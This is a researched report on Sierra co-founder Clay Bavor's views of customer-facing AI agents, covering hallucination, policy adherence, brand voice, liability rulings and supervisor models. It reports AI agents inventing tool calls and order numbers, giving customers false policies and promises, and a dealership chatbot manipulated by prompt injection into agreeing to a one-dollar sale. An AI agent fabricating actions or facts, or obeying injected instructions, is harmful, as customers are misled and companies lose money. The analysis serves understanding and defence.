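# Clay Bavor on hallucination, policy adherence and brand risk in customer-facing AI agents

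## What does Clay Bavor say can go wrong when an AI agent speaks for a company?

Clay Bavor is a co-founder of Sierra, a San Francisco company that builds customer-facing AI agents for other businesses. He studied computer science, joined Google straight from university and stayed for 18 years. He described that career in an August 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. He began in search and advertising, then ran product and design for Gmail, Docs and Drive, and spent his last decade at Google on virtual reality, the image-recognition tool Google Lens and other long-term bets. In March 2023 he left to start Sierra with Bret Taylor, a friend from their early days as product managers at Google. Taylor had just stepped down as co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and later that year he became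 chair of OpenAI's board.

Sierra has grown fast. At its public launch in February 2024, Robison (2024), in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*, counted 30 employees. On November 23, 2026, Taylor and Bavor announced in Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that they were raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. They put annual recurring revenue above $400 million and named JPMorganChase, HSBC, Wells Fargo and Cigna among hundreds of clients. One insurer, Guardian Life, plans to use Sierra's agents for about a million dental-benefit calls a year, according to Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*. At that volume, a fault in one call per thousand would reach about a thousand callers a year. (That rate is an illustration, not a measurement.)

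Bavor has a large financial stake in how companies see the risks of these agents. Sierra gains if the problems look hard enough that a company would rather not build an agent itself, but loses if they look so hard that nobody should deploy one at all. He compared building an agent in-house to buying lumber and cushions to make a sofa: "Most people just want to buy a couch." Robison noted that Sierra expected its experience to count partly because a client's brand was at risk. Bavor's account of failure usually falls between those two points, which fits Sierra's interests but doesn't make it wrong.

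### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces its reply piece by piece and can answer the same input differently each time. Bavor emphasizes that variability. Traditional software gives the same output for the same input and works much as before after a database upgrade, whereas upgrading an LLM may change how it talks. Customers can also say anything to it, in any wording.

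An AI agent is software built on one or more LLMs that converses and takes actions, such as issuing a refund. It acts through tool calls, which Bavor calls function calls. These are requests to another system to do something, such as look up an order or process a return. A hallucination is a false statement, or an invented detail in an action, that an LLM presents as true.

Policy adherence is how closely an agent's words and actions follow the company's rules, which is separate from whether its statements are true. Bavor mentions a client close to healthcare that wants its agent to discuss the full product range without giving medical advice. An agent could give that client's customers correct medical advice and still break the rule. Brand risk is the risk that an agent's words or actions will harm the company's reputation. Joking with a bereaved customer could do that even if the agent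 gets its facts right and follows every procedure.

### The failures on his list

Bavor gives his fullest list of what can go wrong in the Sequoia interview. The setting was friendly, since Sequoia is an investor in Sierra and one of the two interviewers, Ravi Gupta, sat on Sierra's board when the company launched. Even so, Bavor was fairly open about what LLMs did badly.

He began with invented facts, citing Air Canada's chatbot, which had described a more generous bereavement policy than the airline offered. He then turned to missing information. However capable future models become, their training data won't include where a particular customer's order is or which seats she has booked on an upcoming flight. The agent needs a live connection to the company's order and account systems, which usually also lets it change the data in those systems.

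Bavor described call centers with their procedures on the wall as flow charts, full of branches and exceptions. He said that models of the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 generation often had trouble following instructions that complex, and that a model could also make up the tool call itself.

That list had changed in six months. In Semafor's *The company using AI to change customer service* (February 2024), Bavor named hallucination, the lack of live customer data, and the difficulty of making an agent a good ambassador for the brand. By August he had added multi-step procedures and invented tool calls, which are problems for an agent that takes actions but not for a chatbot that only answers questions.

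Bavor also says customers may attempt prompt injection, typing text designed to override the agent's instructions and make it say something it shouldn't. Agents may also fail to end a conversation. In *Stop focusing on the AI drama, says OpenAI chairman*, Jones (2024) relays both founders' story of an early test in which Sierra's agent chatted with a second AI playing the customer. The founders went to lunch and came back to about 2,000 messages of the two systems thanking each other, because neither had a goal that would end the conversation.

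Bavor found that companies almost never had an authoritative manual, and that four or five long-serving employees carried the real procedures in their heads. The written rule might allow returns within 30 days, while staff would accept one at 45 days from a repeat customer. He called this "the policy behind the policy". An agent that knows only the written rule will turn away a loyal customer whom an experienced employee would have helped, but if it also knows the unwritten rule, it can reveal it to anybody who asks cleverly.

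Bavor treats that leak as the danger, and Sierra designs against it. In a February 2024 Wired column, which cur.at reproduces, Steven Levy wrote that the agents hold back the special deal and grant it only to customers who push. A customer who hears "30 days" and gives up has received the official answer, but by Bavor's own account it is not the policy the company actually follows. Human staff do the same thing, but it means that an agent can do exactly what the company wants and still leave a customer with a false impression. Bavor's list does not include this kind of misinformation.

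### The return that nobody asked for in that form

An early prototype of a returns agent at Sierra invented tool calls. The developers gave the model a procedure of about five steps. When a customer wrote something like "I need to return my order," the prototype skipped to step five and called the function that submits a return, filling in a placeholder "johndoe" email address as the username and 123-4567 as the order number.

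Bavor did not spell out the five steps, but an ordinary returns procedure would have the agent identify the customer, find the order, check that it still qualifies, ask how the customer wants the refund and only then submit the request. The prototype broke the procedure by skipping the steps that collect information, and this led to the hallucination. The function that submits the request still takes a username and an order number, and the model generates the tool call as text. With no real values in the conversation, it produced strings in the right format.

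If the system that receives the request checks the invented order number against its records and finds nothing, the request fails, and the worst result may be that the customer wrongly believes a return is under way. If the number happens to match somebody else's order, the return could be recorded on that person's account. Bavor was describing a prototype and reported no harm to a real customer.

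The example shows why an invented action can do more damage than an invented sentence. A customer can doubt a false statement, ask again or check the website before relying on it, but a false tool call takes effect without anyone having to believe it. Money moves or a parcel ships, other systems act on the altered record, and the customer, who sees only the chat, may not find out for weeks. Someone then has to trace the change and reverse it. Some false statements are still more harmful than some false actions (bad medical advice is worse than shoes sent to the wrong address), but a company needs to check what an agent does as well as what it says.

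Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported a small case from November 2026 that follows the same pattern. A tech investor's shopping agent added four cartons of eggs, 72 eggs in all, to an order when his list contained none. The investor had checked out the cart himself, so the error got past a human approval step. The agent had nothing to do with Sierra, and one anecdote can't show how often such errors happen, but it suggests that the fault Bavor described in 2024 still occurred two years later.

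Sierra's agents, meanwhile, can now do more. In Acquired's *How is AI Different Than Other Technology Waves?* (2025), the founders described an agent for the broadcaster SiriusXM that sends a satellite signal to a subscriber's car to get the radio working, and one for the security company ADT that can mail out a replacement battery. The November 2026 funding post also lists loans originated and insurance claims paid among the outcomes for which Sierra charges. A made-up figure in an insurance claim would be a more serious problem than a made-up order number in a shoe return.

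### The company's voice

Bavor thinks an agent can get everything right and still not suit the company it speaks for. He wants it to have the company's manners too, and he told Semafor that this had been among the most interesting challenges. His usual example is OluKai, a Hawaiian-inspired footwear brand that wanted its agent to convey what it calls the Aloha experience. Sierra gave the agent a suitable tone and some knowledge of the Hawaiian language. It once sent a shaka emoji, the Hawaiian thumb-and-little-finger greeting, to an especially friendly customer. Another client, which Bavor did not name, asked for a "language of luxury", with refined phrasing and excellent manners.

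The same emoji would be a mistake at a different company. In the Sequoia interview, Gupta raised the French luxury house Hermès as a hypothetical example (it was not a Sierra client) and guessed that it would not want its agent to answer a customer's emoji with one of its own. Bavor agreed, and contrasted this with OluKai's laid-back style. A 2025 conference talk, summarized by its organizer in *Rise of the AI Architect* (Bavor and Fanelli, 2025), used the example of the clothing brand Chubbies, whose agent is called Duncan Smuthers and makes irreverent jokes. According to the talk, an agent must still reproduce exactly any language that the law or a regulator requires, whatever its persona.

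Most failures of voice are minor. Bavor gave examples of what clients correct, such as too many exclamation points or a missing apology to a plainly frustrated customer. He also pointed out that people are not a perfect baseline. Sierra had heard of a human call-center worker whose ratings collapsed in roughly a third of conversations, the ones in which the worker meowed like a cat.

In Levy's column, the WeightWatchers chief executive Sima Sistani described how sympathetically the company's Sierra agent had treated a member who was canceling because of hardship. WeightWatchers tells members they are talking to a virtual assistant, but without that notice, Sistani said, "I don't think you could tell the difference." If she's right, a good voice also makes a wrong answer more convincing, a tension Bavor doesn't discuss. Customers had more reason to double-check what the clumsy older chatbots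 told them.

### His assessment since 2024

Levy called hallucination perhaps the most worrisome issue for a company like Sierra. Bavor made a similar point that month, telling Semafor that Sierra had built several layers of protection but that "there's no guarantee because AI is non-deterministic".

By August, Bavor was reporting large advances by Sierra and others, but he still called hallucination "an unsolved area" and said nobody could declare victory yet. He was answering a question about what might become possible over the next 18 months, a period that ended around February 2026. Elsewhere in the interview, he said Sierra had reduced the risks enough for clients to deploy agents safely at scale, but also that an agent holding millions of conversations would "inevitably" make mistakes. These statements are compatible if "safely" means that a company can tolerate the error rate and correct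 the mistakes, but Bavor did not say what rate would be tolerable.

Appearing with Taylor at a San Francisco conference in December 2024, Bavor said nobody wants an AI that represents their brand to be "making stuff up", as quoted in Axios' *These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI*. He added that Sierra had tackled the problem directly and that "there's no silver bullet".

There are fewer remarks on record after that. According to the summary of the 2025 conference talk, he advised companies to accept some risk, because this kind of software is probabilistic and waiting for perfection is no use. On Acquired that August, he said that getting an agent to do something "reliably and well" means repeatedly posing and testing hypotheses. Both remarks fit his earlier view, but he doesn't give a judgment on hallucination in either.

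No later statement turned up in which Bavor revises what he said in 2024. The topics listed for his July 2026 interview, 20VC's *Clay Bavor, Sierra Co-Founder* (2026), include open models, token budgets and hiring, and the video's chapter list has no heading on hallucination or policy errors. He may have mentioned the subject in passing, but none of the about a dozen points that Buteau drew from the interview in *Lessons from Clay Bavor* concerns it. The description of a podcast on medical customer service, The Heart of Healthcare's *Inside the Rise of AI Agents with Sierra Co-founder Clay Bavor*, doesn't mention it either. CNBC's *AI agents face the ROI test* comes closest, as it is billed as explaining how Sierra tests agents before they go live.

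The November 2026 funding post, which Bavor signed, mentions guardrails once and doesn't mention hallucination. That may mean he now considers the problem manageable, or equally that a fundraising announcement is a poor place to bring it up. His last direct public judgment on hallucination appears to be the one from December 2024, and the failures he described that year involved agents running on GPT-4-class models.

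## Who pays when the agent is wrong?

The company that deploys the agent to its customers usually pays. The best-known ruling concerns the Air Canada chatbot, which Bavor uses as his first example of a hallucination. German courts and a British regulator have since taken a similar view.

### The Air Canada decision

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the bot replied that customers who had already traveled could still claim the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not consider requests made after travel.

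Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full fare and applied for the reduction on November 17, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada defended itself on three grounds. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Retellings often say the airline made the separate-entity argument outright, but the wording is Rivers's. The airline also said Moffatt could have found the correct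 rule elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but that defense failed because the airline never filed the relevant text as evidence.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The decision's own line items imply damages of C$670.88. Two of its sums are off by C$10, both times to Moffatt's cost.)

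The ruling has little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, and the legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Rivers decided the case from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. A company that files its contract terms might do better.

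### Bavor's version

Bavor told Sequoia Capital that he thought Air Canada's chatbot was "based on an LLM and apparently not much else", but the tribunal's decision doesn't support that. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and no other evidence turned up that it used an LLM. Moffatt's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Earlier LLMs were already on sale, so the date doesn't rule one out, but Bavor said in the same interview that chatbots 18 months earlier had looked like "a pile of hard-coded rules", and Moffatt's chat was even earlier. The reply also reads like text a person wrote in advance, since it gives a fixed deadline and names a form.

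His other details are imprecise. He said the bot made up a much more generous policy, but the discount was real, and the bot was wrong only in saying that it could be claimed after the flight. He said the case went "all the way to court", an error the press also made, for example in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*. He put the sum at about C$500, but Moffatt had claimed C$880. He was puzzled that an airline would fight over so little, and that is almost as puzzling with the correct figure.

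If an employee wrote the wrong rule into a script, this was a content error, not a hallucination. The legal lesson still applies, because Rivers ruled that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. The engineering lesson is less certain. A supervisor, the second AI model that Sierra uses to check replies, might have caught the mistake by comparing the answer with the linked page, but it would have approved the answer if it had checked it against the script instead.

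A German case illustrates Bavor's point better. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, whether the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot said yes and, when questioned further, gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Each time it offered to book an appointment. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, it was undisputed that the company's website texts contained no false claim about the doctors' qualifications. Aesthetify said its contractor had trained the bot only on the company's own texts. If that is right, the bot invented the titles despite having accurate material.

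### Rulings and guidance since 2024

Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this on May 12, 2026. It treated the bot as a technical tool under the company's control, citing as evidence that Aesthetify had been able to stop the false answers. After the association's warning letter, the company had added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court banned the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awarded the association €260 in costs. DLA Piper (2026) likens the company's defense to the one in the Canadian case. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's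 Federal Court of Justice.

In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued, as Air Canada had, that users can check for themselves, but the court rejected that defense (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes the same position. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that if an agent does something illegal, "you are responsible". Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that this applies even where a third party designed or supplied the agent. A British client of Sierra therefore could not pass the blame to Sierra. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the law behind it is. Ashurst's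 *Free agent?* puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's global turnover.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about university admissions and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally recognized expression of intent, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*. It considered the promise an algorithmic output and not a contract, according to Beijing Review (2026). However, Liang sued the AI's maker over a promise to pay him for the AI's own mistakes, while Moffatt sued an airline over the price of its own tickets.

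PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators among those making businesses pay for invented answers. I found no published policy wording that shows whether a company can insure itself against the cost of such answers, or on what terms.

### When a promise binds, and when it only embarrasses

A customer can hold a company to a bot's words in two ways. A misrepresentation claim, like Moffatt's, compensates the customer for a loss suffered by believing a false statement. A contract claim can make the company deliver what the bot offered. In common-law countries, a contract claim generally depends on whether a reasonable person would have taken the words as a serious offer from somebody entitled to make it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a representative who exceeded instructions can still bind a company if the company's own conduct made the representative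 look authorized.

The Chevrolet case of December 2023 fails both tests. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the chatbot of a dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything a customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then offered to buy a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the bot agreed. He had told the bot to agree, so he couldn't reasonably have believed its answer, and he lost nothing by it. The dealership did not sell him the car, but screenshots spread widely online.

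Harder cases lie between Bakke and Moffatt. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Syracuse law journal article on apparent authority, cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose AI assistant made up an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. Shops sometimes cut prices by 80%, so a buyer who simply received the offer would have a better argument than one who spent an hour coaxing it out of the bot.

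Cursor, an AI coding tool, lost customers when its support bot invented a policy in April 2025. It had almost no legal exposure, since each customer had at most a subscription fee at stake. Some users had found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to support and got an email from "Sam", an AI, falsely saying that each subscription covered a single device. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others said they were canceling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized, refunded the user and blamed the logouts on a technical change. Unlike the joke about a one-dollar car, the invented answer gave paying customers with a sincere question a reason to leave.

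Damage of this kind may also fade. Four months later, on Acquired, Bavor said that Sierra's own engineers used Cursor "aggressively".

Publicity can also make a company pay without a court ruling. In 2026, a Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used car. According to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3*, the bot had confused what the customer owed with what the dealer was willing to pay, after a miscommunication by a human employee. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News called.

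### Does paying by outcome shift the risk?

Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays Sierra only when the agent completes the agreed task. Bavor told Sequoia in 2024 that Sierra charges "when we fully solve the customer's problem". On Acquired in 2025, he said success meant that no human had to get involved. He was firmer in an onstage interview at the HLTH healthcare conference in Las Vegas on November 17, 2026. He listed successful appointments, referrals and resolved claims or benefits questions as results Sierra can bill for and said, "If and only if that happens, is there a charge" (Health Data Management, *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings*, 2026).

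Bavor argues that this pricing aligns both sides' incentives. Sierra earns more by resolving more cases with satisfied customers. The client wants to send Sierra as many cases as it can, because each costs a fraction of the $12 or $13 he estimated for a phone call. That is an advantage over software that companies license per user and then leave idle.

Sierra's own posts describe outcome-based pricing more cautiously than Bavor does. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, from December 2024, says only that customers pay nothing "in most cases" when an issue is unresolved or escalated, and it allows for pricing some work by the number of conversations. Bavor had called the model "very simple to explain", but Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) warns, "People telling you it's simple are selling something", and describes the model as more complex than the alternatives to run, contract for and account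 for.

One of the two founders agreed on Acquired that Sierra was "taking on the risk". Sierra does take on the risk that the agent fails to finish the job, but it may not take on the risk that the agent finishes the job wrongly. Moffatt asked a question in the chat, got a clear but wrong answer and left without needing a human. Under a simple definition of success, that case is resolved and the vendor earns its fee. A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would probably have been positive too.

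If the agent had failed to answer, the vendor would have lost only that fee. Even at $13, the figure Bavor gave for a phone call, the fee would be about 2% of what Air Canada had to pay.

Charging per resolution also gives Sierra a financial incentive to have its agents answer when they are unsure, because Sierra gets paid if the agent answers and usually earns nothing if the agent hands the case to a human. But Sierra has reasons not to exploit this, since a client that finds wrong answers can leave.

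Bavor describes the incentives of Sierra and its client, but the person in the chat may want something else. He said on Acquired that a large furniture retailer pays Sierra a commission when the agent adds premium delivery to an order. Sierra's 2024 post lists a "saved cancellation" among the outcomes it can charge for. An agent that exaggerates the benefits of staying subscribed could earn Sierra a fee and leave the client to answer to a regulator.

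Much depends on how an outcome is defined. In the HLTH interview, Bavor said a Sierra agent had doubled mammogram scheduling for a healthcare provider he did not name, but he didn't say how many of the patients who booked went on to have the screening. Health Data Management points out that a booked slot may be in an inconvenient place or outside the patient's insurance coverage. Sierra says it agrees on the criteria for each outcome in advance, so a careful client could ask to pay only for completed screenings, or to get the fee back when an answer proves false.

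### What Sierra's contract says

Sierra's standard terms leave most of the cost of a wrong answer with the client. Under the *Platform Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on August 20, the client acknowledges that output may be inaccurate because LLMs are non-deterministic. The client is also responsible for evaluating the output's "content, nature, tone and accuracy" before relying on it. No company can check every reply before a live agent sends it, so in practice this duty means testing the agent before launch and reviewing samples of its replies afterward.

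Neither side owes the other for lost profits, revenue or goodwill, and goodwill covers much of what Bavor means by brand. With some exceptions, total liability cannot exceed the fees the client paid in the previous 12 months, or twice that for certain data breaches. Such limits are common in business software. Sierra promises to defend the client against claims that Sierra's platform infringes intellectual property, but not against claims arising from what the agent says. The client must defend Sierra against third-party claims that an agent broke the law, to the extent that the agent was "developed by or on behalf of Customer". That wording could arguably include agents that Sierra's staff build for a client.

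Fees are generally non-refundable, and the client has 30 days to dispute an invoice. Air Canada admitted its bot's mistake 89 days after the chat, well after the deadline to dispute a monthly invoice would have passed.

Under Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026), which apply to agents that contact customers first, any commercial offer the agent communicates counts as the client's own. The client must also cover Sierra against most claims over the outreach, including those from regulators. Sierra remains responsible for its own breaches of contract and for running the platform as documented.

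Individual order forms can override these terms, and a bank the size of JPMorganChase has more bargaining power than a shoe brand. Some clients may therefore have negotiated real compensation for wrong answers, but the standard agreement makes its terms confidential.

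## How does Bavor propose to make an agent follow company policy?

Bavor proposes dividing the work among several LLMs and some ordinary code, with other LLMs checking the result, rather than relying on a single model. Sierra sells this arrangement as Agent OS, its platform for building, running and reviewing customer-facing agents. How well it prevents wrong answers matters to clients because they bear most of the cost of one under Sierra's standard contract.

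### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells a shoe retailer's agent that her new pair doesn't fit and she wants her money back. She bought the shoes 38 days ago, and the retailer's published limit is 30 days. (The customer is hypothetical, and the order of the steps is pieced together from Bavor's interviews and Sierra's posts.)

Before the agent goes live, a developer describes the returns procedure in Agent SDK, Sierra's programming language for agents. The language is declarative, so the developer states what the agent should do and Agent OS determines how. The description contains a goal (help the customer return an order), the usual steps, exceptions, and guardrails, which limit what the agent may say or do. Bavor told Sequoia Capital that most of these developers worked at Sierra in 2024.

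Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* describes a supervisor that screens the customer's message when it arrives for attempts to manipulate the agent, including attacks spread over several messages. Agent OS also masks or encrypts personal details before it stores the conversation.

Agent OS can then search the company's documents for passages about returns and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Bavor says this improves factual accuracy because the model can work from the retailer's policy instead of whatever its training data contained about returns. But if the help page is out of date, the answer will be too.

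The documents don't cover this customer, so the agent makes a tool call to the order system to get her purchase date, the price and her earlier orders. Bavor says a single skill may take five to ten calls to different LLMs with different prompts. Smaller models can handle narrow jobs such as sorting requests, and he says models reason better when they have fewer things to handle at once.

The refund decision shouldn't depend on an LLM. Sierra's *The Agent Development Life Cycle* uses a nearly identical case as its example of a "deterministic guardrail", a rule that ordinary code enforces the same way every time. The code subtracts the purchase date from today's date, gets 38 days and refuses the return, whatever the customer types. The post's author is unconfirmed, so its wording can be attributed only to Sierra, but Bavor takes the same position. In his 2025 conference talk with Fanelli,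 he said Sierra's agents can adapt to the conversation but become "fully deterministic where needed".

Fixed code controls the transaction but not necessarily what the LLM tells the customer, so the LLM could still write "your refund is on its way" after the code has refused one. The code also depends on its inputs, so the prototype that invented an order number could have passed a date check if the number had belonged to somebody's recent order. Once the system had confirmed the customer's identity, a safer tool would take the order number from that customer's record and ignore any number the LLM supplied.

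Finally, an LLM drafts the reply and the supervisors check it. Bavor told Axios to think of them as "Jiminy Cricket agents", after Pinocchio's conscience. Each checks one narrow point, such as whether the reply is factual or whether it gives financial advice. In this case a supervisor should detect if the draft promises a refund that the code has disallowed. It can correct the reply or pass the customer to a human, and on high-risk topics Sierra can switch it from observing to intercepting.

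Checking takes time, which customers notice, especially on the phone. Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* says supervisors run in parallel and review each response as the agent generates it. But Bavor said in 2024 that Sierra streams its answers word by word, partly because people associate that with a smart AI. A supervisor can block a false sentence before the customer sees it, but can only correct it afterward. Neither Bavor nor Sierra explains how supervision works with streaming.

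### How much error Sierra tolerates

Sierra tells companies to give up on "perfect adherence" and aim for "bounded error rates". It points out that at scale, a hallucination rate of one in ten thousand means one hallucination every day. It then sorts instructions into four levels of its own, which Bavor has not set out in his interviews.

| Type of instruction | Tolerance for error | Sierra's example |
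|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input, sensitive topics, illegal activities | Lowest; a robotic reply is acceptable | Prompt injection, fraud, questions the agent shouldn't try to answer |
| Brand guidelines, sensitive policies | Lower; close adherence, but with nuance | Handling a remark about a competitor without overreacting |
| Standard procedures and policies | Medium; follow the spirit of the policy | Not pressing a frustrated customer too rigidly for an order number |
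| Phrasing and tone | Medium to high | Light topics, with some room to adapt |

The ranking makes sense for conversation. A stilted refusal to discuss a crime does little harm, while an agent that demands an order number three times from an angry customer may lose her. But Sierra doesn't attach numbers to the levels, so a client can't tell from them how many errors to expect.

The third level, standard policy, includes return policies, and Sierra allows the agent some flexibility there. This is awkward because the Air Canada case was about a misstatement of that kind of rule. An agent can reasonably be flexible about when to ask for an order number, but not about the deadline for a refund unless the company has decided to allow it. A careful client would therefore split this level in two and treat any statement about money or deadlines as strictly as a legal notice.

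### The policy behind the policy

Companies sometimes choose to allow refunds after their stated limit. Under the unwritten 45-day rule in Bavor's example, the customer with the 38-day-old shoes should get her refund if she has shopped there before. Sierra's *Shipping and scaling AI agents* describes a retail client whose agent quotes the shorter limit but applies the longer one to loyal customers.

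Bavor says that keeping such a rule secret takes "interesting architectural choices" but doesn't describe them. One option would be to put the 45-day rule in fixed code and keep it out of the LLM's input. The code would check the purchase date and the customer's history and return only "eligible" or "not eligible". No prompt could then extract the number from the model, although customers could still work it out by comparing their results.

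The agent can probably keep the rule secret more easily than it can stay accurate. Suppose the customer asks how long she has to return the shoes, instead of asking for a refund. If the agent answers "30 days", she may give up on a refund she could have had. If it answers "45 days, in your case", it reveals the rule.

The best answer I can think of is something like "Our published limit is 30 days, but I can check your order if you'd like." It's true, it doesn't reveal the secret number, and it leads her to the refund. But if she asks whether the company ever makes exceptions, "no" would be a lie, and refusing to answer would strongly hint that it does. The company then has to choose between keeping the secret and telling the truth, and it should make that choice before launch instead of leaving it to an LLM. I'd choose the truth, since admitting that exceptions exist would do a retailer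 very little harm.

The hidden rule also complicates the supervisor's check for factual accuracy. A supervisor that has only the published policy will flag a legitimate 38-day refund as a mistake. If it has both rules, it also needs to be told that the agent should quote the published rule but use the hidden one to decide refunds.

### Do LLMs catch their own mistakes?

Bavor justifies supervisors by claiming that LLMs are "better at detecting errors in their own output" than at avoiding them. He compares this to proofreading an email after dashing it off. He adds that telling a model to act as a supervisor seems to make it read more critically.

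Evidence against the simplest version of this claim already existed when he made it in August 2024. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. On a sample of 200 grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because it kept abandoning correct answers.

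Accuracy rose only when the researchers used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop. GPT-4 then reached 97.5% on the math problems. These models are long out of date, but the distinction between checking with and without the correct answers still matters for Sierra. A supervisor with access to the order record can check the purchase date and price against it, but has nothing comparable for checking whether an apology sounds sincere.

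Huang and colleagues also found that on one writing task, clearer initial instructions scored 81.8 alone but 75.1 with a round of self-correction added. This suggests that a client should fix the agent's procedure before paying for another model to check the agent's work.

A later experiment partly supports Bavor. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open-source models not specially trained in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gap was 41.4%. The models could often correct an error but failed to do so in their own text, which is a good argument for handing the draft to a separate reviewer, as Sierra does.

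Those errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as somebody else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These were math and factual errors, and the models had no company documents to check against, so a supervisor at Sierra may do far better. Still, if a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, changing its persona won't supply it.

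I think Bavor's claim is too broad as he states it, but his design doesn't depend on it. Sierra says its supervisors use different LLMs for different tasks, and checking one specific point in a reply is probably easier than writing the whole reply correctly. Sierra could settle the matter by publishing how many errors its supervisors catch and how many good replies they stop, but its posts on supervisors include neither figure.

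### What a second supervisor adds

Both figures matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 replies, of which 200 are wrong. A supervisor that catches 90% of the wrong replies stops 180 and lets 20 through. If it also mistakenly stops 1% of the 9,800 good replies, it raises 98 false alarms, which are 35% of its 278 alarms. If each false alarm led to a phone call at the $12 or $13 Bavor estimates, the client would pay about $1,200 for those calls.

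As the agent improves, a larger share of the supervisor's alarms are false. If only 20 of 10,000 replies were wrong, the same supervisor would catch 18 and stop about 100 good ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. With the original 200 errors, if the supervisor caught only 10.8%, the top of Tsui's range for natural errors, it would miss about 178.

Bavor's remedy for many problems with AI is "more AI", so the client might add a second supervisor that also catches 90% of errors. It would catch 18 of the remaining 20 if its misses are independent of the first one's, but none if it misses exactly the same errors. It may also stop nearly another hundred good replies.

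Research on shared errors suggests that models usually fall between those extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the two best models for the job may not be very independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect among ten LLM judges, models that grade the output of other AI systems. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Even a correlation this low made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

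Applying the same correlation to the two supervisors gives a rough illustration. If each misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, both miss it with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.1 and r = 0.21, that is 2.9%, or about 6 of the 200 errors. The second supervisor is still well worth having, but about three times as many errors get past both as would if their misses were independent.

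Using a different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, another type of automated grader, and found that both made errors on the same cases. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, possibly because the human graders followed unwritten conventions. Call centers have the same problem. Two supervisor models given only the 30-day rule will make the same mistake about a 45-day return, even if different companies built them.

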